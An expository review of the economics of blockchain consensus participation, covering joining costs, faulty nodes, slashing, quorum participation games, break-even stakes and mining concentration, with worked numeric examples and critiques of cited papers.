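The lemma about separating equilibria has better support. A faulty node can do everything an honest node can, and it can also attack. The option to attack cannot make it worse off, because it can choose not to attack.

The value of the option also shows how far a cost keeps honest nodes out first. Averaging over the three cases, the highest joining cost that a faulty node will accept exceeds the honest node's limit by

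p × (share of the profits − punishment)

If an attack has a 10% probability and brings each faulty node 20 with no punishment, an honest node joins if the cost is below 9.1 and a faulty one if it is below 11.1. If the probability is 1%, the limits are 9.91 and 10.11. Only faulty nodes join when the cost is between the two limits, but that range is narrow when an attack is unlikely.

In practice nodes have different costs. Suppose 10% of the population is faulty, the costs of honest and faulty nodes are both spread evenly between 0 and 20, and the other numbers stay the same.

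| Attack probability that nodes expect | Honest nodes that join | Faulty nodes that join | Faulty share among participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 46% | 56% | 12% |
| 50% | 28% | 78% | 24% |
| 100% | 5% | 100% | 69% |

If everyone thinks an attack is 50% likely, the faulty share of the votes rises to 24%, below both one third and one half, so no attack is possible. If everyone is sure of an attack, most honest nodes leave, the faulty share rises to 69%, and the attack can go ahead. With these numbers, the faulty share reaches one third only if nodes put the probability of an attack above 68%, and one half only if they put it above 87%.

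A positive cost therefore allows two consistent outcomes, one in which nodes' confidence keeps the network safe and one in which their panic lets the adversary take control. The most useful reading of the zero-cost theorem is that this panic could not start if every node's cost were below r_v. The example assumes that the reward stays the same however many nodes join, but most networks don't pay this way.

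### When honest nodes are the keener ones

The lemma assumes that faulty nodes value the reward at least as highly as honest ones. But an honest node that uses the network may well value its coins more than a saboteur does. If honest nodes value the reward at 10 and faulty ones at 6, a joining cost of 8 keeps out only the faulty nodes, as long as they see little chance of a successful attack. Ehrlich and Guzova exclude this case by assumption, but it matters because it is the outcome a designer would hope for.

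The result can fail even when the assumption holds, because the assumption is only about average rewards. Suppose every faulty node expects a reward of 10, while half of the honest nodes expect 4 and the other half expect 16. Both groups average 10. If joining costs 12, half of the honest nodes join and none of the faulty ones do.

Some operators also run nodes for reasons other than money, such as liking the project or wanting to check their own payments. Martin and Jung (2018), in *Rationality-proof consensus*, separate altruistic users from rational and malicious ones, but they warn designers against assuming that everyone who is not malicious is altruistic. Goodwill may help keep honest nodes in a particular network, but it is a poor basis for a security proof.

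An attacker can have lower or higher costs than an honest operator. It pays less if it runs its nodes on stolen computing power, but more per coin if it has to buy a large share of the network's coins.

Within the game, punishing faulty nodes by slashing their stake can remove their advantage but cannot reverse it, because an adversary that expects a loss does not attack. Real faulty nodes do not always make that calculation. Ehrlich and Guzova describe their adversary as a formalization of Murphy's Law, so it stands for broken software as well as malice. A validator whose faulty software signs contradictory votes loses stake without having chosen to attack, which gives its operator a reason to leave that a careful operator lacks.

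Attackers who weigh costs and rewards also risk a failed attack, which the game leaves out by assuming that an attack by enough nodes always succeeds. *STAKESURE* (2024) considers an outsider who tries to bribe a third of the validators. A validator can lose its stake only by taking the bribe, and does lose it if the attack fails.

However, *Towards an Optimal Staking Design* (2024) points out that honest validators can also lose stake for conduct that was not malicious. For a fixed set of validators, heavier slashing makes manipulation more expensive, but it can also discourage newcomers and so may shrink the pool of future validators. The risk to an honest validator is often small. If it has a 1% chance each year of a mistake that costs 5% of a $10,000 stake, its expected loss is $5 a year.

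### Why existing networks charge

The obvious objection to free entry is that the price of voting weight limits Sybil attacks. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that a protocol cannot solve the problem without some scarce resource. In *"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains*, Gans and Halaburda (2023) describe deterring attacks as a key rationale for the explicit cost of participation.

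Ehrlich and Guzova accept that weight must be scarce, but object that honest nodes have to pay for it on the same terms as attackers. In proof-of-work and proof-of-stake networks, nodes pay for weight, not for identities, as *Proof of Commitment* (2026) proves in general terms. *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains* (2019) defines a Sybil cost as the extra expense of running several nodes as one player, compared with several players running one node each. As far as its authors knew, that expense was zero in every permissionless blockchain.

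Requiring the same effort from everyone is a serious drawback when participants get no reward for it. The earliest uses of proof of work, against spam and floods of service requests, had this problem. Tsabary, Spiegleman and Eyal (2019), in *Tuning PoW with Hybrid Expenditure*, report that a low requirement failed to deter attackers and a high one burdened honest users, which may be why the idea never caught on.

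Bitcoin eased this problem by paying miners. If honest miners spend 100 on electricity each period, an attacker must also spend 100 to hold half of the votes. The honest miners recover their 100 from the reward, so voting power can be expensive without keeping them out. Their decision to join depends on the cost minus the reward, and a network can raise both together.

The attacker may also recover its spending, because with most of the computing power it can make its own chain the longest and collect the rewards on it. Gans and Halaburda therefore argue that a majority attack can cost nothing. If so, the price of weight keeps out only attackers that cannot raise the money up front.

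### Burned costs and refundable deposits

A miner's electricity is spent whether or not the miner is honest, but a validator gets its stake back if it follows the rules. Gui, Hortaçsu and Tudón (2018), in *A Memo on the Proof-of-Stake Mechanism*, describe this as the difference between a "flow" cost, which an attacker pays only while attacking, and a larger "stock" cost, which the attacker stands to lose. They conclude that proof of stake is safer against attempts to spend the same coins twice.

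If 900 validators each lock up 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, the total stake is 28,800 ether. An honest validator that could have earned 4% a year elsewhere gives up 1.28 ether a year. At least 300 validators must vote twice to finalize two conflicting blocks, and if the penalty is their whole stake, they lose 9,600 ether in total. *Robust Restaking Networks* (2024) uses this minimum, a third of all stake, as the cost of an attack and counts a protocol as secure if the expected profit from attacking is smaller. It treats the difference as a buffer in case a software error destroys part of the stake.

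A refundable deposit separates c_a from c, because the honest node's cost is a small fraction of what the attacker risks. This is the asymmetry Ehrlich and Guzova want, and it does not require free entry. They allow for slashing in the definition of c_a but give it little weight, because nodes are uncertain how well it works.

Their doubt has some basis. Budish and colleagues worked out when a protocol can make an attack expensive for the attacker without harming honest participants.

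The answer depends on whether honest nodes are always online. If they may go offline without notice, an attacker with half of the resources can build a rival history and pretend it heard nothing from the other half. A newcomer cannot tell which half was pretending, so any rule that punishes the attacker would also punish honest nodes if the roles were reversed.

If messages can be delayed without limit, an attacker needs only a third of the voting power to escape. It communicates with two honest groups that cannot reach each other and helps each confirm a different history. By the time the groups compare histories, the attacker has sold its coins.

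Budish and colleagues also designed a proof-of-stake protocol that punishes only the attacker, provided the attacker holds less than two thirds of the stake. It requires every honest stakeholder to stay active and messages to arrive within a known time, which can be days or weeks. The activity requirement makes lazy nodes a problem again. Refundable deposits can make honest participation cheap compared with an attack, but the protocol can reliably punish attackers only if registered honest nodes stay active.

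Punishment can also fail for practical reasons. *Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security* (2022) notes that a protocol can take stake only from validators that have not yet withdrawn it, and only if the chain resumes processing transactions after the attack.

Proof of work has no deposit to confiscate, so its supporters' last resort is to change the puzzle, which would make the attacker's specialized machines worthless. Budish and colleagues call this a scorched-earth response because it would also make honest miners' machines worthless. Ehrlich and Guzova's game assumes that an honest node's cost is the same in all three cases. But under this threat an attack would bring miners a further loss, so honest miners should be more reluctant to join than the game implies.

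One weakness of refundable costs is that a stakeholder can buy coins once and keep the votes, while a miner has to burn electricity in every period to keep its influence. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) examines more generally whether a fixed stock of a resource can sustain influence over many periods without renewed spending.

Ehrlich and Guzova say that an early buyer of stake acquires an option to attack later, when there is more to steal. They use the launch of Tezos, a proof-of-stake network, as a hypothetical example. Its coin sale raised $250 million, and half of the voting power went to 156 accounts. If the account owners kept their coins, they could keep control for about $125 million, however valuable the network became.

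To measure this risk, they imagine an adversary that bought every coin at the lowest price anyone ever paid for it. Suppose a network sold 1,000 coins at $1 and the price is now $50. Half of the coins are worth $25,000 today, but the adversary may have paid only $500. The $500 is a fair estimate of how much money the attacker needed, but it understates the cost of an attack because the attacker could sell its coins instead. If the attack ruins the coin or leads to slashing, the attacker loses the coins' present value, regardless of what it paid for them.

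### Voting weight from money already owned

Ehrlich and Guzova base their remedy, Proof-of-Balance, on an analogy from biology. A peacock's tail is a reliable sign of fitness because a weak bird could not carry it. A tiger's size is just as reliable but adds no extra burden, since tigers grow large for other reasons. Ehrlich and Guzova reason that voting weight should likewise depend on something people already compete to own, and that money is the only resource everyone wants.

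The KRNC protocol would create one unit of voting weight for every dollar, or its equivalent in another currency, that a person held in a bank during a set period. The person would keep the dollar and could spend the unit separately. Nobody would have to buy a coin or waste electricity. An attacker would have to own a large share of the world's money already. The protocol would average balances over time so that nobody could gain much by borrowing money just before the count. At 5% interest, borrowing $1 million costs about $137 for a day but $50,000 for a year.

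Ehrlich and Guzova state as a theorem that the cost of joining is zero if voting weight depends on money. They argue by contradiction. If the cost were positive with money, the best available resource, it would be positive with every other resource too, and by the zero-cost theorem verifiable consensus would be impossible. This contradicts their "viability axiom", under which a suitable equilibrium exists if it is consistent with their model and consensus requires it. The proof therefore largely assumes its conclusion. Ehrlich and Guzova criticize earlier security proofs as tautological for assuming an honest majority, and the same criticism applies to this proof.

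They also overstate the gain in security. Controlling half of the weight would cost $40 trillion, half of the world's money by their estimate. They assume that an attack on Bitcoin costs $2 billion and conclude that their system is 40,000 times as secure, but their figures give a ratio of 20,000.

The larger difficulty is that bank balances are private, so the protocol has to trust someone to report them. In the proposed design, banks report the totals and vote with their customers' weight until the customers choose to withdraw it and manage it themselves. Even if most people who own money are honest, the votes may not be, because a few large banks could hold a third of the weight between them.

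A dishonest bank could also claim weight it has no right to. Ehrlich and Guzova propose limits on how much each bank or currency can claim and a deadline for claims. Before the banks join, a new institution would check balances through services that let customers share their banking data, and users would have to trust it for the time being. *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains* rejects a similar solution. It argues that a trusted party that checked identities could make Sybil attacks expensive, but that relying on one contradicts the purpose of a decentralized system.

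Free weight also removes only part of the joining cost, because somebody still has to run a machine. A customer who leaves the voting to a bank avoids that expense, but then the bank is the participant.

Finally, the weight has a market price once people can trade it. Ehrlich and Guzova acknowledge that the initial distribution sets only an upper limit on the cost of an attack, and that this limit falls if the price does. They count about $75 trillion in electronic balances, so half of the weight would be 37.5 trillion units. If a unit sold for one cent, an attacker could buy that many for $375 billion. At a hundredth of a cent, they would cost $3.75 billion, which is within the range of Ehrlich and Guzova's estimates for Bitcoin. Many holders would have received their weight for free and have no wish to vote, and the lazier they are, the more readily they would sell.

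## How many nodes join when each one's reward depends on the others?

In the examples so far, a node earned the same reward however many others joined. If participants share a fixed sum, each newcomer reduces everyone else's share, and the network settles at a predictable size. If the protocol pays only when enough nodes join, each newcomer makes payment more likely for the others, and the same costs and rewards can produce either a full network or an empty one.

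### Sharing a fixed pot

Suppose a network divides a fixed reward, R, equally among its participants in each period. With N participants, each receives R/N, so nodes keep joining until one more would reduce that share to the joining cost, c, or below. This happens when N is about R/c. If R is 1,000 and c is 10, the 99th participant receives about 10.10 and still gains, but a hundredth would receive exactly 10 and so stays out.

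Economists call this free entry. Bitcoin mining works roughly this way, because a miner with one of N equal machines has a 1/N chance of winning the whole block reward, which on average is worth an equal share. Budish (2018), in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain*, writes the condition as N × c = P, where P is the reward for one block. In early 2018 a block brought 12.5 new bitcoins worth roughly $10,000 each, so free entry implies that miners were spending about $125,000 every ten minutes, or $18 million a day. But N is the number of units of computing power, and one company can own many, so the condition doesn't give the number of independent operators. Budish (2025), in *Trust at Scale*, applies the same zero-profit condition to stake.

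In the model in *Capital Costs Protect the Network* (2026), computing power enters while mining makes an expected profit and leaves while it makes a loss, and the network stops growing or shrinking at only one size. If half of the machines shut down, each remaining machine earns twice as much, which attracts replacements. Cutting the total reward shrinks the network in proportion, so halving it in the example above leaves 49 participants.

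The R/c calculation assumes that all participants have the same cost and can leave without loss. Budish notes that Bitcoin miners can't leave without loss, because their specialized chips are thousands of times better at mining than chips with other uses. A miner who has already paid for these chips will keep running them as long as the reward covers the electricity, so the network can stay larger than R/c for some time after the reward is cut.

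### Needing a quorum

Chaidos and colleagues study protocols that need a minimum number of contributors. Each of n nodes decides whether to join for one period at a cost of c. The protocol then picks each participant independently with probability q. If it picks at least k participants, the quorum, they complete the task and each receives r. If it picks fewer, nobody receives anything. Because only picked nodes can receive r, the average reward for joining is smaller. The model assumes that picked nodes do their work, but a later variant drops this assumption.

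In Bitcoin k is 1, because a single miner can add a block. Ethereum needs two thirds of the votes in committees of at least 128 validators. The payoffs also include the public value, v.

| What the node does | Payoff if the protocol makes progress | Payoff if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out | v | 0 |
| Joins but the protocol does not pick it | v − c | −c |
| Joins and the protocol picks it | r + v − c | −c |

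Suppose first that v is zero, so that nodes care only about the money. This is the case in which the network has to pay the most. A participant earns r only if the protocol picks both it and at least k − 1 of the other participants. Joining is therefore worthwhile if

q × r × P(at least k − 1 of the other participants picked) ≥ c

Chaidos and colleagues prove that this game has at most two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which each node either definitely joins or definitely stays out. Nobody joining is always an equilibrium when k is above 1. Everybody joining is an equilibrium if and only if

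q × P(at least k − 1 of the other n − 1 nodes picked) ≥ c / r

A mixture of participants and abstainers cannot last. Suppose 40 nodes have joined. Each has 39 others to rely on, but a node that joined now would have 40, so it would be more likely to be paid than the current participants are. If the participants at least break even, an outsider would therefore profit by joining. Otherwise, the participants are losing money and should leave.

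The outsider's advantage is q × P(exactly k − 2 of λ − 1 picked), the amount by which one extra participant raises the chance of reaching the quorum. With λ participants, the extra one makes a difference only if the protocol picks it and exactly k − 2 of the other λ − 1. When k is above 1, this advantage is positive whenever the insiders have any chance of being paid.

### The tipping point

If all 100 nodes join a protocol with a quorum of 10, a selection probability of 0.2 and a reward of six times the joining cost c, the protocol picks 20 nodes on average, twice the quorum. Each participant's average reward is 1.2c (0.2 × 6c) times the chance that the protocol picks at least nine of the other 99 nodes.

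| Participants | Chance that the protocol picks at least 9 of the others | Average reward per participant |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10.8% | 0.130c |
| 45 | 53.0% | 0.636c |
| 58 | 83.1% | 0.997c |
| 59 | 84.6% | 1.015c |
| 80 | 98.5% | 1.182c |
| 100 | 99.9% | 1.199c |

Full participation is an equilibrium because each node gains 0.199c and would get nothing by leaving. With 30 participants, each loses 0.87c. An outsider who joined would do little better, since the 31st participant's expected reward is only 0.15c. As participants leave, those that remain are even less likely to be paid, so more leave until nobody is left.

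The tipping point is 58 participants. Each of them has 57 others and earns slightly less than its cost, so it would gain by leaving. An outsider that joined would have 58 others and earn slightly more than its cost, so it would gain by joining. If an insider moves first, the network shrinks to nothing, and if an outsider moves first, it grows to 100. This assumes that nodes reconsider one at a time in response to the current numbers, whereas the game itself is a single simultaneous choice.

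Participation can change abruptly when the reward changes. Full participation requires r to be at least 5.005c. If the reward fell from 6c to 5c, each participant in a full network would earn 0.999c, and an empty network would be the only equilibrium. With a fixed pot, the same one-sixth cut would remove about one sixth of the participants.

A larger reward lowers the tipping point to 44 participants at 10c and 35 at 20c. The empty equilibrium remains at any reward, because no one is paid when fewer than ten nodes participate. In *Blockchain Participation Games with Upfront Contribution Commitment*, Zhang (2026) reaches the same conclusion for an extended version of the game, where no payment that depends on success, however large, gives the first node a reason to join.

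Chaidos and colleagues note that all the willing nodes can keep participating even if close to half of the population is malicious or indifferent and never joins. In the example, they keep participating if up to 41 nodes stay away. If 42 stay away, the other 58 cannot all cover their costs and the network empties. An adversary with 42% of the nodes could therefore stop this protocol by never joining, which breaks no rule. Raising the reward to about 7.5c would keep 50 willing nodes in, but they would reach the quorum in only 56% of periods at q = 0.2, compared with 96% at q = 0.3, so the claim depends on a large enough q.

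### When nodes also value the protocol

If v is above zero, a node also gains from joining when it is decisive, that is, when the protocol picks it and exactly k − 1 others. The condition for joining becomes

q × [r × P(at least k − 1 others picked) + v × P(exactly k − 1 others picked)] ≥ c

As the network grows, the term with r rises towards r, while the term with v eventually falls towards zero because a large network rarely depends on one node. If the v term falls faster than the r term rises, taking part can be worthwhile for the nodes inside but not for those outside, so a partly full network can be stable.

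Chaidos and colleagues prove that such a network still has at least (2 − q)(k − 1)/q participants if v is no greater than r. In the example this is 1.8 × 9 / 0.2 = 81, and with q = 0.3 it would be 51. They state the bound for every equilibrium with any participants, but their proof covers only those in which some nodes stay out. If the whole population were 60 identical nodes, all of them could join at a reward of 6c, although the bound is 81.

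Zhang gives a formula for any v, which for this game comes to

smallest possible number of participants = (k − 1) × [1 + (1 − q)(r + v) / (q × v)]

This gives 81 when v equals r and 99 when v is two thirds of r. If v is any smaller, no mixed outcome is possible among 100 nodes. Even when the minimum is reached, the reward must also fall in the right range, which runs only from 4.987c to 4.997c when v equals r. Below that range nobody joins, and above it the only equilibrium with any participants is the full network. So in a network like this, public value as large as the reward hardly changes the conclusion that everybody joins or nobody does.

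Public value also saves the network very little money. Without it, the network pays out at least 100c per period on average to support full participation, exactly what the 100 nodes spend. A public value of 6c per node reduces this only to 99.8c, because in a full network a node is decisive only once in about 3,000 periods.

### The older problem of threshold public goods

Economists studied a similar game long before blockchains. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, consider a good, such as a bridge, that everyone can use if enough people each make a fixed contribution. The blockchain game is the same as theirs if there is no reward and the protocol picks every participant.

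In that version, exactly k contributors is an equilibrium. With a quorum of 10, each of the ten knows that the good depends on its contribution, and none of the other 90 has a reason to contribute because the quorum is already met. Palfrey and Rosenthal also consider a rule that refunds contributions when there are too few. Every pure equilibrium without refunds remains one with refunds, including the one in which nobody contributes, even though a contributor would now lose nothing if the quorum were missed.

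Random selection spreads the work across more nodes, but they still have an incentive to abstain. Suppose the 100 nodes receive no reward and each values the protocol at 40c. At the stable equilibrium, 53 nodes join and the protocol makes progress in only 64% of periods. If all 100 joined, it would make progress in 99.8% of periods, and every node would be better off, even after subtracting its cost, than any node is at the equilibrium. But a single node that left the full network would save c and lose only about 0.013c in public value.

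The equilibrium with exactly k contributors also requires the nodes to know which of them should contribute. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, study groups whose members cannot coordinate this way, so everyone contributes with the same probability. In their example, at least two of four players must contribute, and contributing costs one fifth of the benefit. This game has three equilibria, with contribution probabilities of 0, about 8% and about 69%. The 8% equilibrium is unstable. If people contribute slightly less often, they all stop, and if they contribute slightly more often, the group moves to 69%.

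Nöldeke and Peña prove that, for a given quorum, the chance of providing the good in the best of these equilibria falls as the group grows. Participants earn a private reward whenever the protocol succeeds, including the many times their own contribution made no difference. The reward therefore solves this problem, although it does not solve the problem of getting started.

### Whether the empty network is a practical worry

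Chaidos and colleagues regard the empty equilibrium as an artifact of how they define the game. They point out that real blockchains have large and active populations. They also argue that the empty equilibrium would not last, since any coalition of at least k nodes could gain by joining together.

When full participation is an equilibrium, no group of nodes can gain by abstaining together. Abstaining is most attractive to a node when everyone else contributes, because the protocol is then most likely to succeed without it. If several nodes abstain together, each gets less than it would by abstaining alone, which at an equilibrium is already no better than contributing. Zhang proves that this also holds when nodes have unequal chances of being picked. The result covers only coalitions that stop contributing, not an adversary that profits from damaging the ledger, because the table of payoffs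 omits such profits.

The claim about k nodes is too optimistic when the selection probability is fixed. If ten nodes joined the example network together, the protocol would have to pick all ten for anyone to be paid, which happens about once in ten million periods when q = 0.2. The reward would have to be almost ten million times the cost to make joining worthwhile. At a reward of 6c, the coalition needs 59 members for joining to be worthwhile.

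The claim does hold if the protocol adjusts q to the number of participants. Suppose it aims to pick 20 nodes per period and picks everyone when there are 20 or fewer. Ten nodes can then start the network by themselves, and each earns 6c. The rule also limits the network's size. Twenty payments of 6c total 120c, so in a large population entry again stops near R/c, at 119 participants. Many networks can adjust this way because they keep a list of registered participants. But if 100 nodes register and 70 of them never switch on, q stays at 0.2 and the other 30 have the odds shown in the table.

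Pointing to real blockchains is weak evidence because a network that failed to attract participants is no longer around to be counted. A new network also has to attract them before anyone has seen it work. Shin (2026), in *Tokenomics and blockchain fragmentation*, asks how much a validator must earn when it cannot predict what the others will do. *Metastablecoin Fragmentation* (2026), a blog post on the paper, sets out the calculation. Every contributor earns r if at least a fraction κ of all validators contribute, and nothing otherwise. A validator that considers every level of participation equally likely puts the chance of success at 1 − κ, so it contributes only if

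r ≥ c / (1 − κ)

The required reward is 3c if the quorum is two thirds of the validators and 10c if it is 90%. No reward is large enough if everyone must contribute.

The same reasoning makes the example network look less secure. A node that considers any number of other participants from 0 to 99 equally likely puts the chance of at least nine being picked at 55%. It joins only if the reward is at least 9.1c, compared with 5.005c for a node that is sure everyone else will join. At 6c, a full network can keep running, but nodes with no idea how many others will join would not start it.

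Georganas, Kiayias and Penna (2025), in *Airdrop Games*, are more hopeful about new networks. They study airdrops, in which a project gives free tokens to possible contributors in the hope that they will make the system valuable. In their model, contributors usually choose what pays best but sometimes make mistakes, which can move the group from one equilibrium to another. When mistakes are rare, the group ends up at the equilibrium with the highest "potential", which in this game is one player's token reward minus all contributors' combined costs.

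In one example, ten people each receive tokens worth $10 if five of them contribute, and each contributor pays $1. The potential is 10 − 5 = 5 when five contribute and 0 when nobody does, so the process favors success. If the cost were $3, the potential with five contributors would be 10 − 15 = −5 and the process would favor nobody contributing, although each of the five would still gain $7. The same method gives a required reward of 9.1c in the 100-node example, the same as for the undecided node. Mistakes therefore help a network start only if the reward is well above the minimum that keeps it running.

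Even then, Georganas and colleagues find that participation reaches the desired level in a reasonable time only if costs are low. They see this as an advantage of recruiting operators who already run nodes for another blockchain, since they can add a second service cheaply.

A network can also wait until it has enough participants before asking anyone to run a node. When Ethereum launched its proof-of-stake chain in 2020, holders first sent ether to a deposit contract. Sigma Prime's *Lighthouse Update #32* (2020) explains that the chain could start only once there was enough ether for 16,384 validators, and not before a set date. A shortage would have delayed the launch, but no validator would have run up costs on a chain with too few others. Depositors still took some risk, because they locked up their ether before the launch.

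According to The Block's *Eth2 deposit contract passes threshold needed for Phase 0 to launch* (2020), deposits passed the required 524,288 ether only about nine and a half hours before the cutoff for the earliest launch date, after growth sped up on 20 November and again on the 23rd. Forkast (2020) described the prospects as uncertain until the final hours and reported that the chain would begin with 21,063 validators, 29% more than it needed. The late rush fits the idea that nodes wait to see whether others will join, although people also leave things until a deadline for other reasons. Ethereum could also recruit from holders of an established currency, an advantage most new networks lack.

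## Which nodes find it worth joining?

The nodes in the basic participation game were identical, so they faced the same odds and usually made the same choice. Real operators differ in how much stake or computing power they have and in what they pay to run a node. These differences decide who joins, because a node's income usually grows with its stake while much of its cost does not.

### The break-even stake

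Kwon and colleagues, in *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains*, treat the cost of running a proof-of-stake node as a fixed amount and its reward as proportional to its stake. If the yield is the reward per year for each dollar staked, the yearly profit is

profit = yield × stake − fixed cost

An operator who spends $50,000 a year and earns a 6% yield therefore needs about $833,000 of stake to cover the cost. That assumes the operator owns the stake. Many operators vote mostly with coins that other people have assigned to them, and they keep only a commission, which is a percentage of the rewards those coins earn. For them

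break-even stake = fixed cost / (yield × commission)

With a 6% yield and a 5% commission, the operator keeps 0.3% of the stake each year and needs about $16.7 million.

| Yield | Commission | Break-even stake at a cost of $50,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 10% | $8.3 million |
| 6% | 5% | $16.7 million |
| 3% | 5% | $33.3 million |
| 6% | 1% | $83.3 million |

The break-even stake is proportional to the fixed cost. A node that costs $180 a month to run, like the Cardano example, would need only $720,000 in stake to break even at a 6% yield and a 5% commission.

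A holder can also use the formula to decide whether to run a node or delegate their coins to someone else's. With a 5% commission, delegating earns 5.7% a year and has no running costs, while running a node earns 6% minus $50,000. The extra 0.3% covers the $50,000 only if the holder has at least $16.7 million. Someone with $1 million would make $10,000 a year by running a node and $57,000 by delegating. The joining rule only requires a node to make a profit, but a holder who can delegate may earn more that way, so many nodes that would make money never start.

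The same yield and costs limit how many operators a network can support. If the stake is worth $10 billion and every operator charges 5%, they share $30 million a year, which covers the costs of at most 600 operators. Halving the yield halves that number. The operators with the least stake are the first to fall below the break-even point. An operator with $1 billion of stake needs a commission of only 0.083% to cover its $50,000 annual cost, so it can undercut smaller operators.

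### A cutoff by selection probability

In the quorum game, stake affects participation through the selection probability, q, because a protocol usually picks nodes with more stake more often. Chaidos and colleagues extend their model to nodes with different values of q but the same joining cost, and set the public value to zero. They prove that any equilibrium with participants has a cutoff value of q. Nodes at or above the cutoff join, and the rest stay out. At least k nodes must join.

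To see why, suppose a small node joins while a larger one stays out. If the larger node joined too, the protocol would pick it more often than the small one. It would also have one more node contributing alongside it than the small node has now. The larger node would therefore earn more than the small node does now. Since the small node at least covers its cost, the larger one would gain by joining, so this arrangement can't be an equilibrium.

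The theorem makes equilibria easy to find because, for each possible cutoff, it is enough to check that the smallest participant covers its cost and that the largest abstainer would not gain by joining.

Chaidos and colleagues give an example with four nodes. The protocol picks each of the two large nodes with probability 1/2 and each of the two small ones with probability 1/4. Joining costs 1, the reward is 5 and the quorum is 2. This game has three equilibria.

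| Who joins | Average reward of a large node | Average reward of a small node | Chance of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 if it joined alone | 0 if it joined alone | 0% |
| The two large nodes | 1.25 | 0.94 if it joined too | 25% |
| All four | 1.80 | 1.02 | 48% |

When only the large nodes take part, a small node that joined would have a 1/4 chance of selection, and at least one large node would be selected with it three quarters of the time. Its average reward would be 5 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 0.94, which is less than its cost. If both small nodes joined, each would earn 1.02 on average, because the other small node might also be selected with it, but neither gains by joining alone.

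The effect of changing the reward depends on which nodes have already joined. Nobody joins if the reward is below 4. From 4 to 4.92, the large nodes may join but the small ones won't. Between 4.92 and 5.33, the equilibria are nobody, only the large nodes, and everybody. Above 5.33, the only equilibria are nobody and everybody. If all four nodes have joined and the reward drops from 5 to 4.5, both small nodes leave and the large ones stay. Restoring the reward to 5 would not bring the small nodes back if each decided alone, because that takes a reward above 5.33.

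The middle outcome does not always exist. In a second example, Chaidos and colleagues lower the large nodes' selection probability to 1/3 and raise the reward to 8. Two large nodes on their own would then earn only 0.89 each, so again either everybody joins or nobody does.

Chaidos and colleagues find the theorem somewhat reassuring, since it means that richer holders will "do their duty". But it depends on every node having the same cost. If costs differ, a hobbyist with a spare computer may join while a company with more stake and a hired engineer stays out.

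### Miners with cheaper power

Costs differ most in mining, because electricity is much cheaper in some places than in others. *Bitcoin: A Natural Oligopoly* (Arnosti and Weinberg, 2018) studies miners who compete for a fixed reward. Each miner decides how many machines to run and receives a share of the reward equal to its share of the computing power.

The cheapest miner does not take over the whole network, because each machine it adds reduces what its existing machines earn. For a miner with 40% of the computing power, 40% of what a new machine wins comes out of its own pocket. Miners therefore stop expanding when a further machine would add no more than it costs. This gives

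share of computing power = 1 − (miner's cost per machine / reward per machine)

Suppose each machine earns 10. A miner whose machines cost 8 each will hold 20% of the computing power, and one whose machines cost 9.50 each will hold 5%. Anyone whose machines cost 10 or more each stays out. The total number of machines adjusts until the shares add up to 100%.

If one miner's costs are 20% below another's and the more expensive miner takes part, the cheaper one must have at least 20% of all the computing power. To decide whether to join, a prospective miner can work out how much lower each cheaper miner's costs are, in percent, and add up the results. It joins only if the total is below 100. With three miners who are 20% cheaper and five who are 10% cheaper, the total is 110, so it stays out.

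Arnosti and Weinberg also work through a case with any number of miners, where the lowest-cost miner pays 1/2 per machine, the next pays 2/3, the next 3/4, and so on. Only seven join, even though no miner pays more than twice as much as the lowest-cost one. The lowest-cost miner has 43% of the computing power, and the two lowest-cost miners together have 67%.

If all costs are equal, every miner joins with the same share. But if large miners get more than a proportional share of the reward, some miners may stay out even when costs are equal. Arnosti and Weinberg model this by raising each miner's number of machines to a power slightly above 1 before dividing the reward. At most 21 miners take part when the power is 1.05, and at most 11 when it is 1.1. An established miner can then keep out a newcomer with lower costs, so the miners who take part are not always the most efficient.

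When Arnosti and Weinberg wrote in 2018, four mining pools produced more than half of all Bitcoin blocks, and a study they cite found that eleven large organizations controlled most of the computing power. This concentration fits their model, although the model does not explain why miners form pools. They suggested that proof of stake would suffer less from unequal costs, since everyone pays about the same price for a coin, but running a node still has a fixed cost.

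### What full decentralization would require

Kwon and colleagues ask whether any reward system could lead to a network of many equally powerful operators, which they call full decentralization. They give four conditions that together guarantee it. Enough nodes must make a profit, operators must not gain by merging their nodes, no operator may gain by splitting one node into several, and the gap between the richest and poorest operators must close over time.

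Fixed costs violate the second condition. If ten operators each spend $50,000 a year on a node, they can save $450,000 a year by sharing one node.

The conditions also conflict with each other. Suppose one holder has 100 coins and another has 1. If rewards are proportional to stake, the richer holder earns 100 times as much and stays 100 times as rich. A network could narrow the gap by paying in proportion to the square root of the stake, so that the richer holder earned only 10 times as much. But that holder could split the coins evenly among 100 accounts and go back to earning 100 times as much. The network could deter splitting by paying less when there are more nodes, but then small holders would gain by merging. Kwon and colleagues prove that only proportional rewards, which don't narrow the gap, discourage both splitting and merging.

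A Sybil cost, an extra charge on anyone who runs several nodes, would solve this problem. Without one, poorer operators could catch up with richer ones only by luck. Kwon and colleagues calculate that if the richest operator starts with 10,000 times the resources of the poorest, the two have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of ever becoming equal. In one Bitcoin mining pool, the largest miner had about 70,000 times as much computing power as a miner near the bottom of the range.

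They also counted the addresses producing blocks in October 2018. The latest 10,000 Bitcoin blocks came from 62 addresses, four of which had produced half. On Tezos, which uses proof of stake, there were 245 addresses, nine of which had produced half. An address may belong to a pool with thousands of members, and one owner may have several addresses, so these figures are not a count of people.

Equality is a very strict standard. Brünjes, Kiayias and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Sharing Schemes for Stake Pools*, call it significantly more demanding than their own aim of giving operators power in proportion to stake. A protocol can also be safe without equal operators, since the faulty share of the votes can be below the threshold even in a very unequal network.

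### When the largest holders stay out

The cutoff theorem predicts that large holders join first. In *Blockchain Monetary Policy, Strategic Participation, and the Dynamics of Decentralization*, Ferraioli, Penna and colleagues (2025) predict the opposite because they assume that a coin's price depends on how widely the participating stake is spread. Joining has no direct cost in their model, but a large holder may still stay out because its presence makes the network look concentrated, which lowers the price of the coins it already owns.

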